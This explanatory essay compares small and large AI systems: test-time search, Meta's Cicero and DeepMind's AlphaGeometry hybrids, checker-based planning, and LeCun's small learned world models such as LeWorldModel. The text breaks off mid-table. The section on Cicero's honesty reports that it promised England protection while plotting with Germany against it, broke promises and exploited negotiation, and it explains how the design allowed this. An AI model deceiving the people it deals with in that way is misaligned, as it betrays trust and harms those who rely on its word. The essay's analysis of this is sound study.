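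A developer who plans for many attempts also has a reason to train the small model for longer, because a higher success rate reduces the number of attempts each answer needs. The title of *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) states this claim. "Overtraining" usually means training on more text than the Chinchilla ratio recommends.

Developers of the largest models use run-time compute too. Opus 5.5 and its rivals reason at length before they answer, and in Yang's mathematics test a single attempt could use up to 131,072 tokens. Much of the evidence for small models with search compares them with a large model that answers once, but the large model often also improves when it gets more attempts. In Liu's experiments, search raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 83.8% to 91.8% on MATH-500. When Galanti and colleagues gave both of their coding models 50 attempts,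 the 32-billion-parameter model found a correct program for more of the tasks than the 7-billion-parameter model, by only 1.4 percentage points on BigCodeBench but by 5.7 points on LiveCodeBench, where the problems are harder.

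## What happens when a small language model is joined to a planner or a proof engine?

Meta's Cicero (2022) and DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) each join a small language model to a separate program. In Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, a planner decides what to do and the language model talks to the other players. In AlphaGeometry, a proof engine makes the deductions and the language model suggests new points to draw. By contrast, a system that samples many answers and keeps the best still relies almost entirely on its language model.

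### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe. The map has 34 supply centers, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players first talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at once. A unit can add its strength to another player's attack, and players rarely get far without allies, but they don't have to keep their promises to each other.

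AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing only against itself, but self-play alone isn't enough for Diplomacy, because the program may settle on habits that people don't share. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that one program trained this way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several people, even without dialogue. They therefore used records of 125,261 human games, about a third of which included dialogue, with nearly 13 million messages.

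Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters. Its developers pretrained it on internet text, then fine-tuned it on messages from Diplomacy games. If the pretraining used as much text as GPT-3's, it took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a four-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That estimate excludes the planner, whose training included self-play.

A language model trained this way would only imitate how people talk. To let the planner control it, the researchers labelled each training message with an intent, meaning the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if the conversation ended there. The model learned to write a message that fits the intent, the board and the conversation so far. During a game, the planner supplies the intent.

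### One turn, step by step

In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, Cicero plays France, is fighting England, and has just offered a truce.

Cicero first predicts what every player will do. A network trained on human games estimates how likely a person would be to choose each move, given the board and the conversation. These probabilities are the anchor policy, τ. But people also try to win, so the planner assumes that each player i chooses a policy π_i, a set of probabilities for the possible moves, that maximises:

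U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ × D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here u_i is player i's expected value when the other players follow their own policies, π_−i. A network trained by self-play estimates this value. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from the human one, and is zero when they are identical. λ sets the weight of human-like play relative to winning.

For fixed predictions about the others, the best policy gives each move a a probability proportional to:

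τ_i(a) × e^(Q_i(a)/λ)

Q_i(a) is the expected value of the move. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but A is worth 0.30 and B is worth 0.40. With λ = 1, the planner predicts a 22% chance of B, almost the human rate. That chance rises to 40% with λ = 0.1 and 97% with λ = 0.02. The planner repeats this calculation many times, with each player responding to the latest predictions about the others, and averages the results.

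England's reply affects the prediction through τ. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England's fleet will leave the Channel if England accepts the truce, and about a 90% chance of an attack if England replies that it can't trust France. To predict a player's moves, Cicero uses only its own conversation with that player, because an enemy can't react to an alliance it hasn't heard about.

Cicero then chooses its own move, the one with the highest value of:

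u_i(a, π_−i) + λ × log τ_i(a)

For this step λ is only 0.003. A move that people make a hundred times less often than another loses 0.014 in value, so Cicero can depart from human habits when that helps it. If England accepts the truce, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, Cicero attacks Edinburgh. If England agrees but also asks France to give up positions in Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because the planner calculates that leaving would make France too vulnerable.

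Next, the planner gives the language model an intent made up of Cicero's planned move and a move for the recipient. The recipient's move is the one that would help Cicero most, out of those the recipient is likely to make. The resulting message therefore tends to contain a request that the recipient might carry out.

Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. A group of 16 classifiers checks for nonsense, and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter rejects messages that don't fit the intent. A third recalculates how everyone would probably act after reading the message, and rejects it if that lowers the value of Cicero's plan, for example because the message reveals an attack. Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest one when the turn ends.

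Expert players judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations to measure how much the intents helped:

| What the language model received | Fits the board (%) | Fits the plan (%) | High quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62 | 76 | 21 |
| Conversation and board | 84 | 83 | 29 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87 | 93 | 37 |

### Cicero against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the points, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal split among seven players would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and won a tournament with 21 participants. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, so people had little time to bargain elaborately or wonder about an odd message.

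Most of Cicero's strength probably came from its planner. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 games, although people who knew that a program was playing could usually identify it from its messages. Copies of Cicero filled three to five of the seven places in each game, so Cicero would have won between 10 and 17 games even if all the players had been equally strong.

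### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", because its messages are based on the moves it intends to make that turn. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game they cite, Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to attack England while promising to protect England.

Cicero's design allows such behaviour in several ways. The planner sets intents only for the current turn. Intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year isn't based on any plan. Cicero also replans after every message, so a statement that was true when sent can be false by the time orders are due. In a test, the filter for messages that contradict the plan caught only 65% of them. The value filter can also block a true statement because it would help an opponent.

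*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, observed that it learned to exploit features of the negotiation phase. This is unsurprising, since Cicero's objective gives little weight to keeping a promise. When Cicero chooses its move, the term λ × log τ favours moves that fit the conversation, but λ is so small that a slight gain in expected value can outweigh it. The claim that Cicero is honest is fair only in the sense that it usually describes its current plan, and other players could not rely on it to keep its word. The researchers also didn't tell players until after the experiment that one player in each game was a program, because they feared that people would treat it differently.

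### AlphaGeometry on one problem

Diplomacy has no program that can say whether a message was a good one. In geometry, a program can check every step of a proof. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, used this to build a system that takes turns between an engine and a language model:

1. The engine derives every statement it can from what the problem gives.
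2. If the statement to be proved is among them, the system stops.
3. Otherwise, the language model proposes a new point or line.
4. The engine adds it to the diagram and continues.

In triangle ABC, the sides AB and AC are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine fails to find a proof, so the language model adds a point D halfway between B and C. The engine can then derive that BD equals DC. The triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides match, and the angles at B and C must be equal. A much harder problem, from the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), needed three new points.

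The engine combines geometric rules with algebra on angles, ratios and distances. For example, it can derive b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, since a + c equals both 2b and 2d. It can derive everything that follows from a diagram in seconds or minutes, but it cannot choose which of infinitely many possible points to add.

The language model learned to make that choice without seeing any human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, ran the engine on them, and traced each result back to the facts it depended on. When a proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the theorem, that point became an example of a useful addition. The process took 72 hours on 100,000 processors and produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which included such additions.

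The language model has 151 million parameters. If its training ran for the full planned schedule, it took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual formula.

### What the engine and the model each contributed

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the IMO since 2000:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Wu's method, the previous best | 10 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
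| Engine with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with suggestions from human-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist (estimate) | 25.9 |

The engine solved 14 problems by itself, and adding the small language model raised the total to 25. Adding GPT-4 instead raised it only to 15, although GPT-4's training run was about 4,000 times as large. The small model had been trained on millions of proofs, while GPT-4 had instructions and a few examples, so the comparison measures the value of specialised training more than the value of being small. AlphaGeometry also didn't need an exhaustive search, since it still solved 21 problems when it kept only 8 candidates at a time instead of 512.

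Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42 of 50 problems covering all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. The first version solved 27 of these, and an average gold medallist would solve about 41. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) credits several improvements, including a new language model based on Google's Gemini. But much of the work went into the hand-built parts. The team extended the system's formal language, which raised the share of IMO geometry problems it could express from 66% to 88%, and made the engine over 300 times faster. Without the language model, the new engine still solved only 16 of the 50 problems.

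General pretraining mattered surprisingly little for AlphaGeometry2. Models trained from scratch on synthetic proofs did about as well as Gemini models that had already been trained on mathematics, though combining the two kinds helped. One language model working with the proof engine could solve 27 problems after only about 200 million tokens of training. The system's formal language limited it more. Six of the eight problems it missed involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which the language can't express.

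### Suggesting and checking plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more general design. A language model suggests a complete plan, and external checkers test it. If a checker finds an error, a controller sends the model a description of it, and the model tries again. Some checkers enforce hard rules, such as a budget, while others judge style. Experts help write the rules once for each kind of task, and users clarify their goals. Nobody prompts the model between attempts, partly because a person who keeps prompting it may give away the answer without noticing.

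Kambhampati's group found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked when it planned alone. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, a standard plan checker, the success rate rose to 82% on Blocks World, where the task is to restack blocks, and 70% on a package delivery task. The rate was only about 10% on a version of Blocks World with disguised names. Any plan the checker accepts is guaranteed to obey the stated rules, but the checker can't help if the model never suggests a correct plan. GPT-4 could not replace the checker. When it criticised its own answers to a map-colouring type of puzzle, it did worse than with no criticism because it rejected correct answers.

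Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues then tested the design on everyday scheduling in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with one direct attempt and with up to ten rounds of checking.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, checked | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
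| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

As in the coding experiments, the checkers used the benchmarks' own grading code, so a user would probably see smaller gains. However, GPT-4-Turbo could write checkers that, after small corrections, worked equally well. Hard problems remained difficult even with checking, which raised Claude's total on trips through ten cities from 8 correct plans out of 200 to 15.

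### General models without the engine

The first half of Kambhampati's title, that LLMs can't plan, soon became outdated. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave language models 360 new planning tasks, with no tools and no feedback. Some tasks involved hundreds of blocks, while an earlier standard test had used at most five. They also replaced all the names with random strings, which makes no difference to an ordinary planner. The last row of the table shows one of the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

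| System | Tasks solved | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds of task from their structure despite the disguise, so it may have drawn on similar problems from its training. But on the four kinds it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than before.

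General language models improved just as quickly at olympiad mathematics. In early 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of the 50 geometry problems. That July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's IMO, including the one on geometry. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof engine. They also worked on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, which AlphaGeometry can't attempt. However, people had to grade their proofs, whereas AlphaGeometry's engine verifies each step itself.

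The evidence from Diplomacy is more limited. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately. Cicero doubled the average human score, so adequate play doesn't show that general models have caught up with it. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model trained further for the version without negotiation and tested against opponents that included Cicero, but Cicero's search was switched off in most of those tests to save time.

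### Overtaken or absorbed?

The results in planning and mathematics fit Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation overtake hand-built ones. They also fit a different explanation, that large systems overtook the hybrids by adopting their search and checking.

The planning scores give some support to the second account. Corrêa and colleagues think that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer case because more is known about how it was made. It solved 157 tasks, although its base model didn't need a very large pretraining run. R1 learned to reason partly from programs that checked its answers to mathematics and coding problems. In this kind of training, the verifier is used before the model is released, and the model then tries and discards ideas in its own written reasoning. That reasoning can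 be long. On the disguised tasks, Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Scale still matters in this account. DeepSeek's early attempts to teach small general models in the same way mostly failed, so a model may need a lot of pretraining before it can learn a search method. OpenAI and Google don't publish how much compute they use for pretraining and for later practice, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes to the planning ability of GPT-5 or Gemini.

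Conventional planners are still the better choice for many uses. They can solve some of these tasks within seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips. Scorpion Maidu also solved 31 of the route-planning tasks for planetary rovers, while Gemini solved 16. Corrêa and colleagues checked every plan from a language model with VAL, because the models don't guarantee that their plans are correct. A company that let Gemini schedule its deliveries would want a checker too, and that half of Kambhampati's proposal still holds.

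### The price in expert work

The hybrids needed little training compute but a lot of skilled labour. Cicero's team included three people who supplied Diplomacy expertise and labelled data, as well as the engineers who built the planner, the intent labels and the filters. Someone would have to rebuild most of that for another game. To move AlphaGeometry's method to a new field, researchers would need a formal language for the field, a generator of random problems, a deduction engine, and a way to trace each result back to its premises. Trinh and colleagues point out that formal languages for combinatorics are still at an early stage. LLM-Modulo requires less of this labour, since a language model can draft the checkers, but an expert still has to confirm that the rules are right.

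This makes a hybrid attractive to someone with one valuable, well-defined problem, but not to a laboratory that wants a single system for thousands. All three designs also depend on rules that people can write down exactly, such as how armies move, what follows from two equal sides, or which flights exist. Nobody can write out what each movement will do to the cloth when a robot folds a shirt, so a planner would need a model that learned to predict this from data.

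## How would a system plan with a small learned world model?

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a complete design for a machine that learns how the world works mostly by watching it, then uses what it has learned to plan. It is a position paper without experiments, and LeCun acknowledges that almost all of its ideas are older. LeWorldModel, the 15-million-parameter network that took about 10^18 FLOP to train, implements the central part of the design.

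### Six modules

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup from a table to a sink. LeCun divides the work among six modules:

- Perception turns camera images into a compact description of the current state, including where the cup is.
- The world model predicts the result of a proposed action, such as closing the gripper.
- The cost module gives each state a number, which is higher for worse states.
- The actor proposes actions and looks for a sequence with a low total cost.
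- The short-term memory records states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, for example by making the cost fall as the cup gets closer to the sink.

The cost has a fixed part and a learned part:

C(s) = Σ u_i × IC_i(s) + Σ v_j × TC_j(s)

Each IC_i is an intrinsic cost, which a designer writes and training can't change. One might rise when the motors strain, and another when the battery runs low. The TC_j terms make up the critic, a network that learns to predict intrinsic costs before they arise. For training, it takes a past state s_τ from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time δ later, and reduces the squared error:

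(IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ))²

If the robot's battery has previously died far from the charger, the critic can learn to assign a high penalty to being far away with half a charge. AlphaZero's value estimate similarly lets the program judge a position without playing the game to the end.

The configurator sets the weights u and v, so it can switch off even a supposedly fixed cost by setting its weight to zero. LeCun warns that complex changes to the intrinsic costs could make the machine's basic drives, including any safety rules, hard to control, and he would rather give that flexibility to the critic.

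### Reacting and planning

LeCun's machine can choose an action in two ways. When it reacts, it passes the current state through a policy, a network that returns an action immediately. When it plans, it goes through these steps:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]) for each step.
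4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and steps 3 to 5 repeat until the total stops falling.
6. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again.

Engineers have long controlled machines this way, using a method called model-predictive control. They traditionally write the model's equations by hand, while LeCun's system would learn its model and part of its objective from data.

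Planning takes much more computation than reacting, because the world model has to run many times for each decision. But the system can train its policy to imitate the actions the planner chose, so that next time it can react with roughly the action it would have planned. DeepMind's chess transformer learned from Stockfish's searches in a similar way.

LeCun also wants every module to be differentiable. A program can then calculate how a small change to each action would affect the cost and adjust the actions to lower it, as training adjusts parameters. This works badly when the cost jumps, for instance when a gripper moves one millimetre further and touches the cup. For such cases, he suggests search methods that don't need these calculations.

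### Planning at several levels

A robot can't plan a long journey one small movement at a time, because its predictions get worse with every step and there are too many possible futures to consider. If each step can turn out in two ways, 20 steps can lead to more than a million futures. LeCun therefore proposes a stack of world models, in which the lower levels predict fine detail a short way ahead and the higher levels predict further ahead in less detail.

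In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) gives the example of travelling from an office in New York to Paris. The top level's objective is to minimise the distance to Paris, so it plans to go to the airport and catch a plane. Being at the airport then becomes the goal of the level below, which plans to minimise the distance to the airport by going down to the street and taking a taxi. This continues down to the movements of individual muscles. An "action" at a high level is therefore a condition that the level below has to meet.

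Some things are easier to predict at a high level than in detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) uses the example of a cook making crêpes. An observer can predict that the cook will mix flour, milk and eggs and then fry the batter, but not the exact path of the cook's hands for more than a moment.

LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into such subgoals, and called it the most mysterious part of the proposal. This is a serious gap because a general system must break up tasks that nobody prepared it for. Language models already do this well enough to run useful agents, so a designer could use one as the configurator. But the system would then depend on the language model's training run as well as the world model's much smaller one.

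### Why predict summaries instead of pixels?

A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is limited. Video has far too many possible frames for that. Each 224 × 224 pixel image in LeWorldModel contains 150,528 colour values, each with 256 possible levels. A network that predicted a single frame instead would blur whatever is uncertain, as GraphCast did with storms. If a car at a fork turns left half the time, the predicted frame would show a faint car on both roads.

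Most of the detail in a frame is also irrelevant. A driver needs to predict where other cars will be, but not how the leaves beside the road will move. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares this with the physics of gases, where a simple law gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and quantity, without using the positions of individual molecules.

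The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) applies this idea to neural networks. An encoder turns the current frame x and the next frame y into summaries, s_x and s_y, which are lists of numbers. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x and the action a. Training reduces the distance D between the real summary and the predicted one:

D(s_y, Pred(s_x, a, z))

The extra input z represents what the current frame doesn't show, such as which way a car will turn (0 for left, 1 for right). A planner can try both values to predict both outcomes. The encoder can leave out details such as the leaves on trees, because the predictor doesn't have to generate an image of them.

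Summaries plausibly let a small network use its parameters on what matters for the task. When Maes and colleagues also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct its images, its success rate at pushing a block into place fell from 96% to 86%, though they tested it on only 50 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. LeCun's 2024 slides go too far in claiming that networks that generate every detail don't work for images. Maes and colleagues, who include LeCun, list several networks that predict pixels well enough to simulate games such as Minecraft.

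### How training can collapse

Predicting summaries creates a problem that predicting pixels doesn't, because the network also produces the targets it is trained to predict. If the encoder gives every frame the same summary, such as a list of zeros, the predictor can always output zeros and have no prediction error. Researchers call this collapse. A collapsed model is useless for planning because every state appears to match the goal, so every plan appears to reach it.

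Researchers have several ways to prevent collapse. Contrastive methods also show the network pairs of frames that don't belong together, and train it to give them a high error. LeCun argues against this approach because the number of mismatched pairs it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the summary. DINO-WM, an earlier world model, uses a pretrained encoder, DINOv2, and keeps it fixed so it can't collapse. But DINOv2 was trained on about 124 million images, so DINO-WM depends on a larger training run, much as a distilled language model depends on its teacher.

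In his 2022 paper, LeCun favours a third approach, training the encoder to make its summaries informative as well as predictable. PLDM, another earlier world model, does this with a seven-term loss whose weights developers have to balance, while LeWorldModel needs only two terms.

### How LeWorldModel learns

LeWorldModel's encoder has about 5 million parameters and turns each frame into a summary of 192 numbers. Its predictor has about 10 million parameters and estimates the next summary from an action and up to three recent frames. The training program adjusts both at once to lower this loss:

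L = ‖predicted summary − actual summary‖² + 0.1 × SIGReg

The SIGReg (Sketched-Isotropic-Gaussian Regularizer) term keeps the summaries spread out. It is lowest when the summaries in a batch follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Checking 192 dimensions together is difficult, so the program projects the summaries onto 1,024 random lines and checks whether the values along each line fit this curve. By the Cramér-Wold theorem, a distribution that matches the bell curve along every line also matches it in all dimensions together.

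A small example shows how the check penalises collapse. If the numbers along a line are symmetric about zero, the program compares the average of cos(t × h), where h is each number, with e^(−t²/2), the value for a standard bell curve, at several values of t. At t = 1, the bell curve's value is 0.61. If every summary has collapsed to zero, the average is 1 and the squared difference is 0.15. If half of the numbers are −1 and half are 1, the average is 0.54 and the squared difference is only 0.004.

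Summaries that never change would keep the prediction term low, and random ones would keep the SIGReg term low. To lower both, the encoder has to capture things that differ from frame to frame but are still predictable, such as the position of a block. The bell curve that SIGReg imposes may not suit every environment. Maes and colleagues suspect that it explains LeWorldModel's weaker results in their simplest environment, where a dot moves between two rooms and there is little to summarise.

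LeWorldModel contains only part of LeCun's design:

| Module in LeCun's proposal | What LeWorldModel has |
|---|---|
| Perception | the encoder |
| World model | the predictor, with one level and no extra input z |
| Intrinsic cost | none |
| Critic | none |
| Actor | a program that samples and compares plans |
| Short-term memory | up to three recent frames |
| Configurator | none; a person supplies a picture of the goal |

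A person sets a goal by giving the system an image of the desired result, which the encoder summarises. The system scores each plan by the squared distance between the goal's summary and the summary predicted for the end of the plan, where a smaller distance is better. It can therefore use the same trained model for different goals in the model's environment without learning a new scoring rule for each.

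### A plan worked out by hand

LeWorldModel's planner uses a sampling procedure called the cross-entropy method. A toy problem with one number as its state can show how it works. The state starts at 0, the goal is 3, and the planner has two moves. The world model is simply:

next state = state + move

The planner scores each pair of moves by (final state − 3)², where lower is better. In the first round, it draws pairs at random from bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It keeps the two pairs with the lowest scores, sets the new means and standard deviations to match them, and draws again. The table shows six possible draws in each round, sorted by score.

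| Round 1 moves | Final state | Cost | Round 2 moves | Final state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.64 | 1.2, 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 1.2, 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.3, 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 5.29 | 1.1, 1.2 | 2.3 | 0.49 |
| −0.4, 0.9 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.8, 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.81 |
| −1.0, 0.6 | −0.4 | 11.56 | 1.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3, −0.9 | −0.6 | 12.96 | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.69 |

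The best two pairs in round 1 have average moves of 1.0 and 1.1, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3. Round 2 therefore searches a smaller region closer to the goal. Its best two pairs have average moves of 1.25 and 1.45, which would end at 2.7. If the best pairs in round 3 are (1.3, 1.6) and (1.3, 1.7), the average plan is 1.3 followed by 1.65. It ends at 2.95, and its squared distance from the goal is 0.0025.

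The robot now makes the first move, but the floor is slippery and it reaches only 1.1 instead of 1.3. If it continued with the old plan, it would end at 2.75. Instead, it observes its real position, plans again, and finds that it needs a move of about 1.9. Replanning keeps errors in the world model from building up over the journey.

For the block-pushing task, LeWorldModel's planner draws 300 candidate plans in each of up to 30 rounds and keeps the best 30 each time. Each plan has five steps, and each step covers five timesteps of the simulation. The system carries out the whole plan before it takes a new observation, so it plans twice in a test of 50 timesteps. Planning less often reduces computation, but the system can't correct a mistake in the middle of a plan.

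One such plan requires 45,000 predictions (300 × 30 × 5). With a 10-million-parameter predictor, these take at least 9 × 10^11 FLOP, close to what AlphaZero's network used for one chess move in DeepMind's comparison. About a million plans would use as much compute as LeWorldModel's whole training run.

LeCun prefers to adjust the actions by calculating how they affect the objective, but the best version of this method succeeded on 84% of the block-pushing tests, compared with 96% for sampling. However, sampling can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans even when a very different plan would be better still, and it becomes much less effective as the number of actions to choose grows.

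### Ruling out a forbidden state

Suppose the robot in the toy problem must avoid a wet patch between 1 and 2. The designer can add 100 to the cost for every predicted state in that range. The plan with moves of 1.3 and 1.65 then has a cost of just over 100, because the first move leaves the robot on the wet patch. A plan with moves of 0.9 and 2.1 has a cost of zero, because the robot jumps over the patch and lands on the goal.

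This works only if the planner checks every predicted state. LeCun's 2024 slides apply such "guardrail" costs to the whole path, but LeWorldModel scores only the final state, so a safe route and a dangerous one get the same score if they end in the same place.

The robot's choice also depends on the size of the penalty. If every route had to stop on the wet patch, staying at 0 would give a total of 9 and crossing would give 100, so the robot would choose the lower total and stay. With a penalty of 5, it would cross.

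Averaging sampled plans can also turn safe plans into a dangerous one. A plan that moves 0.9 and then 2.1 avoids the patch, and so does one that moves 2.1 and then 0.9. Their average moves 1.5 twice, which lands in the middle of the patch. LeWorldModel's planner takes its final plan from the average of the last round, so a designer who added guardrails would need to check the averaged plan before the robot carried it out.

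The rule is harder to write for an actual world model such as LeWorldModel than for the toy problem, where the state is a position and anyone can say which positions are forbidden. LeWorldModel's state is a list of 192 unlabelled numbers, so somebody would have to train another network to recognise danger in them, and that network could be wrong. The predictor also skips four of every five timesteps, so a short collision might never appear in the predicted states. A guardrail can only be as reliable as the predictions and the danger detector it depends on, although LeCun describes systems of this kind as safe by design.

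### Has a child seen more than a language model has read?

LeCun argues for learning from video partly by comparing amounts of data. In his 2024 slides, he assumes that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes a second. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10^15 bytes. He compares this with 2 × 10^13 bytes of training text for a language model and concludes that the child has seen 50 times more data.

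LeCun has since used a lower rate of about 2 megabytes a second in total, which gives:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

Meanwhile, training texts have grown. At three bytes per token, 36 trillion tokens make 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, so the fiftyfold difference has disappeared.

The comparison also depends on the unit. The child has as much data as the language model in bytes, but less than a hundredth as much in the pieces that each network processes, which are patches for video and tokens for text. Uncompressed video of 224 × 224 pixels produces 2 megabytes a second at about 13 frames a second. LeWorldModel divides each frame into 256 patches, so four years of such video would contain about 2 × 10^11 patches.

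Raw bytes are a poor measure of information, because one video frame is usually almost the same as the next. LeCun (2022) made a similar count in slides for a colloquium, estimating a few bits for some samples in reinforcement learning and millions of bits per sample in learning from video. But JEPA works by discarding most of those bits. LeWorldModel reduces an image's 150,528 colour values to 192 numbers, and it performed worse when it had to keep enough detail to redraw the image.

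Repetition has some value, since a network that learns by prediction needs recurring patterns. Video also contains information that text leaves out. The sentence "the cup fell off the table and broke" takes fewer than 50 bytes but doesn't give the cup's speed or path. LeCun's stronger argument, which doesn't depend on how many bytes a child receives, is that people rarely write down this kind of common sense.

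Children born blind learn to speak, reason and find their way around without any of this visual data, which is a problem for the argument from vision. They do have touch, sound and movement, so their example doesn't show that text alone is enough. It may show that acting on the world matters more than watching it. Babies repeatedly drop toys and watch what happens, while most internet video doesn't record what anyone was trying to do. LeCun's 2022 paper leaves open how much a machine can learn by watching alone.

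Even if the argument is right, it is a reason to use different training data, but not necessarily smaller training runs. LeCun (2025) presents JEPA as a universal architecture for foundation models. One JEPA model, V-JEPA 2, was trained on over a million hours of video, according to its abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. That is more than 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake.

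A 1-billion-parameter encoder could process as much video as a child sees in four years (2 × 10^11 patches) once with about 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the threshold for a very large run. But nobody has shown that a network can learn as much from that video as a child learns from four years of life.

### Do language models already have world models?

Many researchers reject LeCun's view that language models lack a model of the world, arguing that predicting text well requires representing what the text is about. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

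Such a model can predict familiar sequences well and still be too inaccurate for planning a new route. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on directions for taxi journeys in New York. It nearly always gave legal turns, but the map implied by its answers contained streets that don't exist, and its directions got much worse when the researchers added detours.

Larger models have since become much better planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa's planning tasks than a leading conventional planner did, which required it to keep track of how each action changed the state. LeCun's earlier slides, from 2024, list planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. LeCun and Manyika discuss systems that generate many answers and select the best, which LeCun says are no longer pure language models. He may be right, but leading laboratories now build systems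 that reason at length before answering, so a criticism of pure language models has little bearing on their current products.

LeCun also argues in his slides that language models must fail on long answers because small errors compound, the same arithmetic that Sinha and colleagues applied to long tasks. He assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. World models have the same problem. LeWorldModel feeds each prediction back into its predictor, and Maes and colleagues warn that errors accumulate over longer plans. To limit this, their system plans only a short way ahead and then observes the world again. A language model can similarly get new information by running its own code and reading the error messages.

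The dispute is therefore more about how precisely language models represent the world than about whether they do. A language model can explain how to fold a shirt, but a planner controlling a robot's hand has to predict how far the sleeve will move when the hand pulls it two centimetres to the left. Very little text contains that information.

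## What have small world models achieved so far?

The precision that robots need is easiest to measure in simulation, where the simulator records every object's exact position. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel in four simulated environments against PLDM, which also learns from scratch, and DINO-WM, which uses the existing encoder DINOv2 and trains only a predictor.

| Environment | Task | Result |
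|---|---|---|
| Push-T | push a T-shaped block into a target position | LeWorldModel 96%, DINO-WM 92%, PLDM 78% |
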